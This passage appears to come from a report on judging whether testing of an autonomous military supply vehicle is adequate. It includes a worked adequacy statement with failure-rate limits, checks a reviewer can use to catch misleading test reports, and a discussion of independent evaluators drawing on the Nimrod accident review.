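- **Engineering judgement.** Two relied partly on experience when the boundary between enough and too little was unclear.

None of these alone settled whether the test was adequate. One participant used assurance cases but found that they did not establish what counts as "safe enough", which may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement. Two said that safety arguments were harder to make for systems that learn, partly because the choice of scenarios was difficult to justify.

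The study can't show how common these practices are. Seven of the nine participants came through the researchers' existing contacts, and the researchers relied on what participants told them without inspecting the companies' tests. Still, the nine worked in different companies and countries, and none reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. A reviewer should therefore expect any adequacy statement to include engineering judgement. That judgement becomes a problem when the writer presents it as a measurement, or leaves out who made it or what they based it on.

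### An adequacy statement for the supply vehicle

Suppose the testers divided the 1,000 live trips in proportion to real use. By the earlier exposure figures, 65% of trips take place by day on paved roads or gravel, so 650 of the test trips did too. None of the 1,000 trips had a dangerous failure. Before the first trip, the planners had set a limit of 5 dangerous failures per 1,000 trips for supervised use, which takes 598 clean trips to support. The statement might read:

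> The test was adequate to support a decision to use one supply vehicle, with its current software, for up to 200 daytime deliveries on paved roads and gravel before 31 March, with a driver on board. It was not adequate to show that the vehicle meets its target of at most 1 dangerous failure per 1,000 trips, or to support use at night, at dusk, on mud or without a driver. We made 650 test trips in the permitted light and on the permitted surfaces, covering 91 of the 92 possible pairs of listed conditions. No trip had a dangerous failure or needed the test driver to prevent one. The 95% upper limit is 4.6 dangerous failures per 1,000 trips. This limit does not apply to snow without a satellite signal or to thick dust, because we made no trips in either. The dispatcher must send a human-driven lorry if the forecast gives at least a 20% chance of snow and the route includes a stretch with poor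 reception. The driver must take over if snow is falling and the receiver reports no signal, or if dust hides the next marker post. The service's head of acquisition accepts the remaining risk, including the risk to people on foot, and the head of logistics agrees on behalf of the users. New driving software, a dangerous failure, enemy jamming or a fifth override of the dispatch rule suspends this permission until the testers have reviewed the evidence.

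The upper limit is 4.6 per 1,000 rather than 3.0 because 350 of the 1,000 trips took place in conditions that the decision excludes. The testers would have been wrong to quote all 1,000 trips in support of daytime use. Excluding those conditions also reduces the number of possible pairs from 135 to 92, because only one light level and two surfaces remain.

The head of logistics can't accept this risk alone. At the upper limit, 200 trips would produce about 0.9 dangerous failures, and if 1 in 100 of those kills someone, the chance of a death is about 0.9%. Under MIL-STD-882E, that is a high risk. The driver's reactions should lower it, but the calculation leaves them out because nobody has measured how often the driver would react in time.

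The statement doesn't show whether the planners chose the limit of 5 just because they knew they would have about 650 trips, so the reviewer should also check when and why they set the limit.

### What a reviewer should look for

A reviewer can find some failures by reading the statement alone, but has to compare it with the original plan and the raw logs to find others.

| Failure | How it shows | Would an independent evaluator help? |
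|---|---|---|
| Coverage without its denominator | A percentage with no list of conditions, or no mention of whether it counts levels, pairs or triples | Yes |
| Conditions dropped after failures | The final list is shorter than the one in the test plan | Yes, with access to the first plan |
| Trips left out of the count | The dispatch record shows more trips than the test report | Yes, with access to the raw logs |
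| Reused test data | Each version does better on the old data but not on new data | Yes, by keeping some data secret from the developers |
| A gap accepted without authority | The signer's post doesn't match the level of risk, or the signature comes after the first exposed trip | Yes |
| A limit no user could follow | Dispatchers disagree about the same forecast | Partly, though users are better judges |
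| A condition nobody listed | It may not show until the vehicle meets it | A little, because someone new may think of it |

**Dropped conditions.** Suppose four of the 1,000 trips end in dangerous failures, all among the 40 trips on mud with a full load. The upper limit is then 9.2 per 1,000. If the testers reclassify full loads on mud as outside the envelope, they have 960 clean trips and a limit of 3.1. This is legitimate if the vehicle will stay off mud when it is full and the statement makes that a limit on use. It is misleading if the results exclude these trips but the vehicle will still make such deliveries. The statement should also mention the four failures, because they may have a cause that also exists in other conditions.

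**Missing trips.** Participants told Song and colleagues that engineers couldn't reproduce some critical failures and that complete vehicle logs were hard to obtain. Testers might use either problem as an excuse to leave out a trip. If 20 of the 1,000 trips have no usable log, discarding them raises the limit only from 3.0 to 3.1 per 1,000. But if two of those 20 trips had dangerous failures, the correct limit would be 6.3. The reviewer should ask why each log is missing, since a violent stop can damage the recorder. Testers should count a failure even if they can't reproduce it.

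**Reused data.** Suppose engineers test 20 versions of the driving software on the same 200 recordings, and each version fails on a different random 1% of cases. Any one version has a 13% chance of passing all 200, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 94%. If the engineers choose that version and report 200 clean results, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.5%, even though trying 20 versions made a clean result likely. In practice, the versions would share many failures, so the 94% figure would differ, but the engineers should still test the chosen version on recordings they didn't use to choose it.

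A reviewer can find an unworkable limit by giving the statement to a dispatcher who did not help write it. If the dispatcher has to ask what "poor reception" means, the planners need to mark the stretches with poor reception on a map.

### How far independence helps

An independent evaluator has less reason to hide a bad result. This helps when test conditions have been dropped or trips are missing, because the developer may sincerely believe that an awkward failure "doesn't count". But independence is of little use if the evaluator can't see the original plan, lacks the time to read the logs, or doesn't understand the system. After the 2025 cuts, DOT&E was still legally independent, but some of its staff were overseeing programmes outside their expertise.

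Funding can also weaken independence. Under US law, the programme that wants its system approved also pays for the operational test. This gives the programme influence, which the Director can limit through the power to approve the test plan and its projected funding. A company that hires its own assessor has no such constraint. The signer should find out who chose the assessor, who can end the contract, and whether the assessor can publish an unfavourable opinion.

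In 2006, a British air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE Systems, which prepared the aircraft's safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, a separate company acting as independent adviser, had supported the work without checking it properly. The review also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades, and QinetiQ didn't challenge that assumption.

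An independent evaluator can also be too cautious. If the vehicle injures someone, people may blame the evaluator who called the test adequate, but they rarely blame an evaluator when another month of tests delays fuel. This is a good reason for the evaluator to judge the evidence and for someone responsible for both the deliveries and the people on the track to make the decision. Before signing, that person should ask which records, trips or experts the evaluator requested and didn't get.
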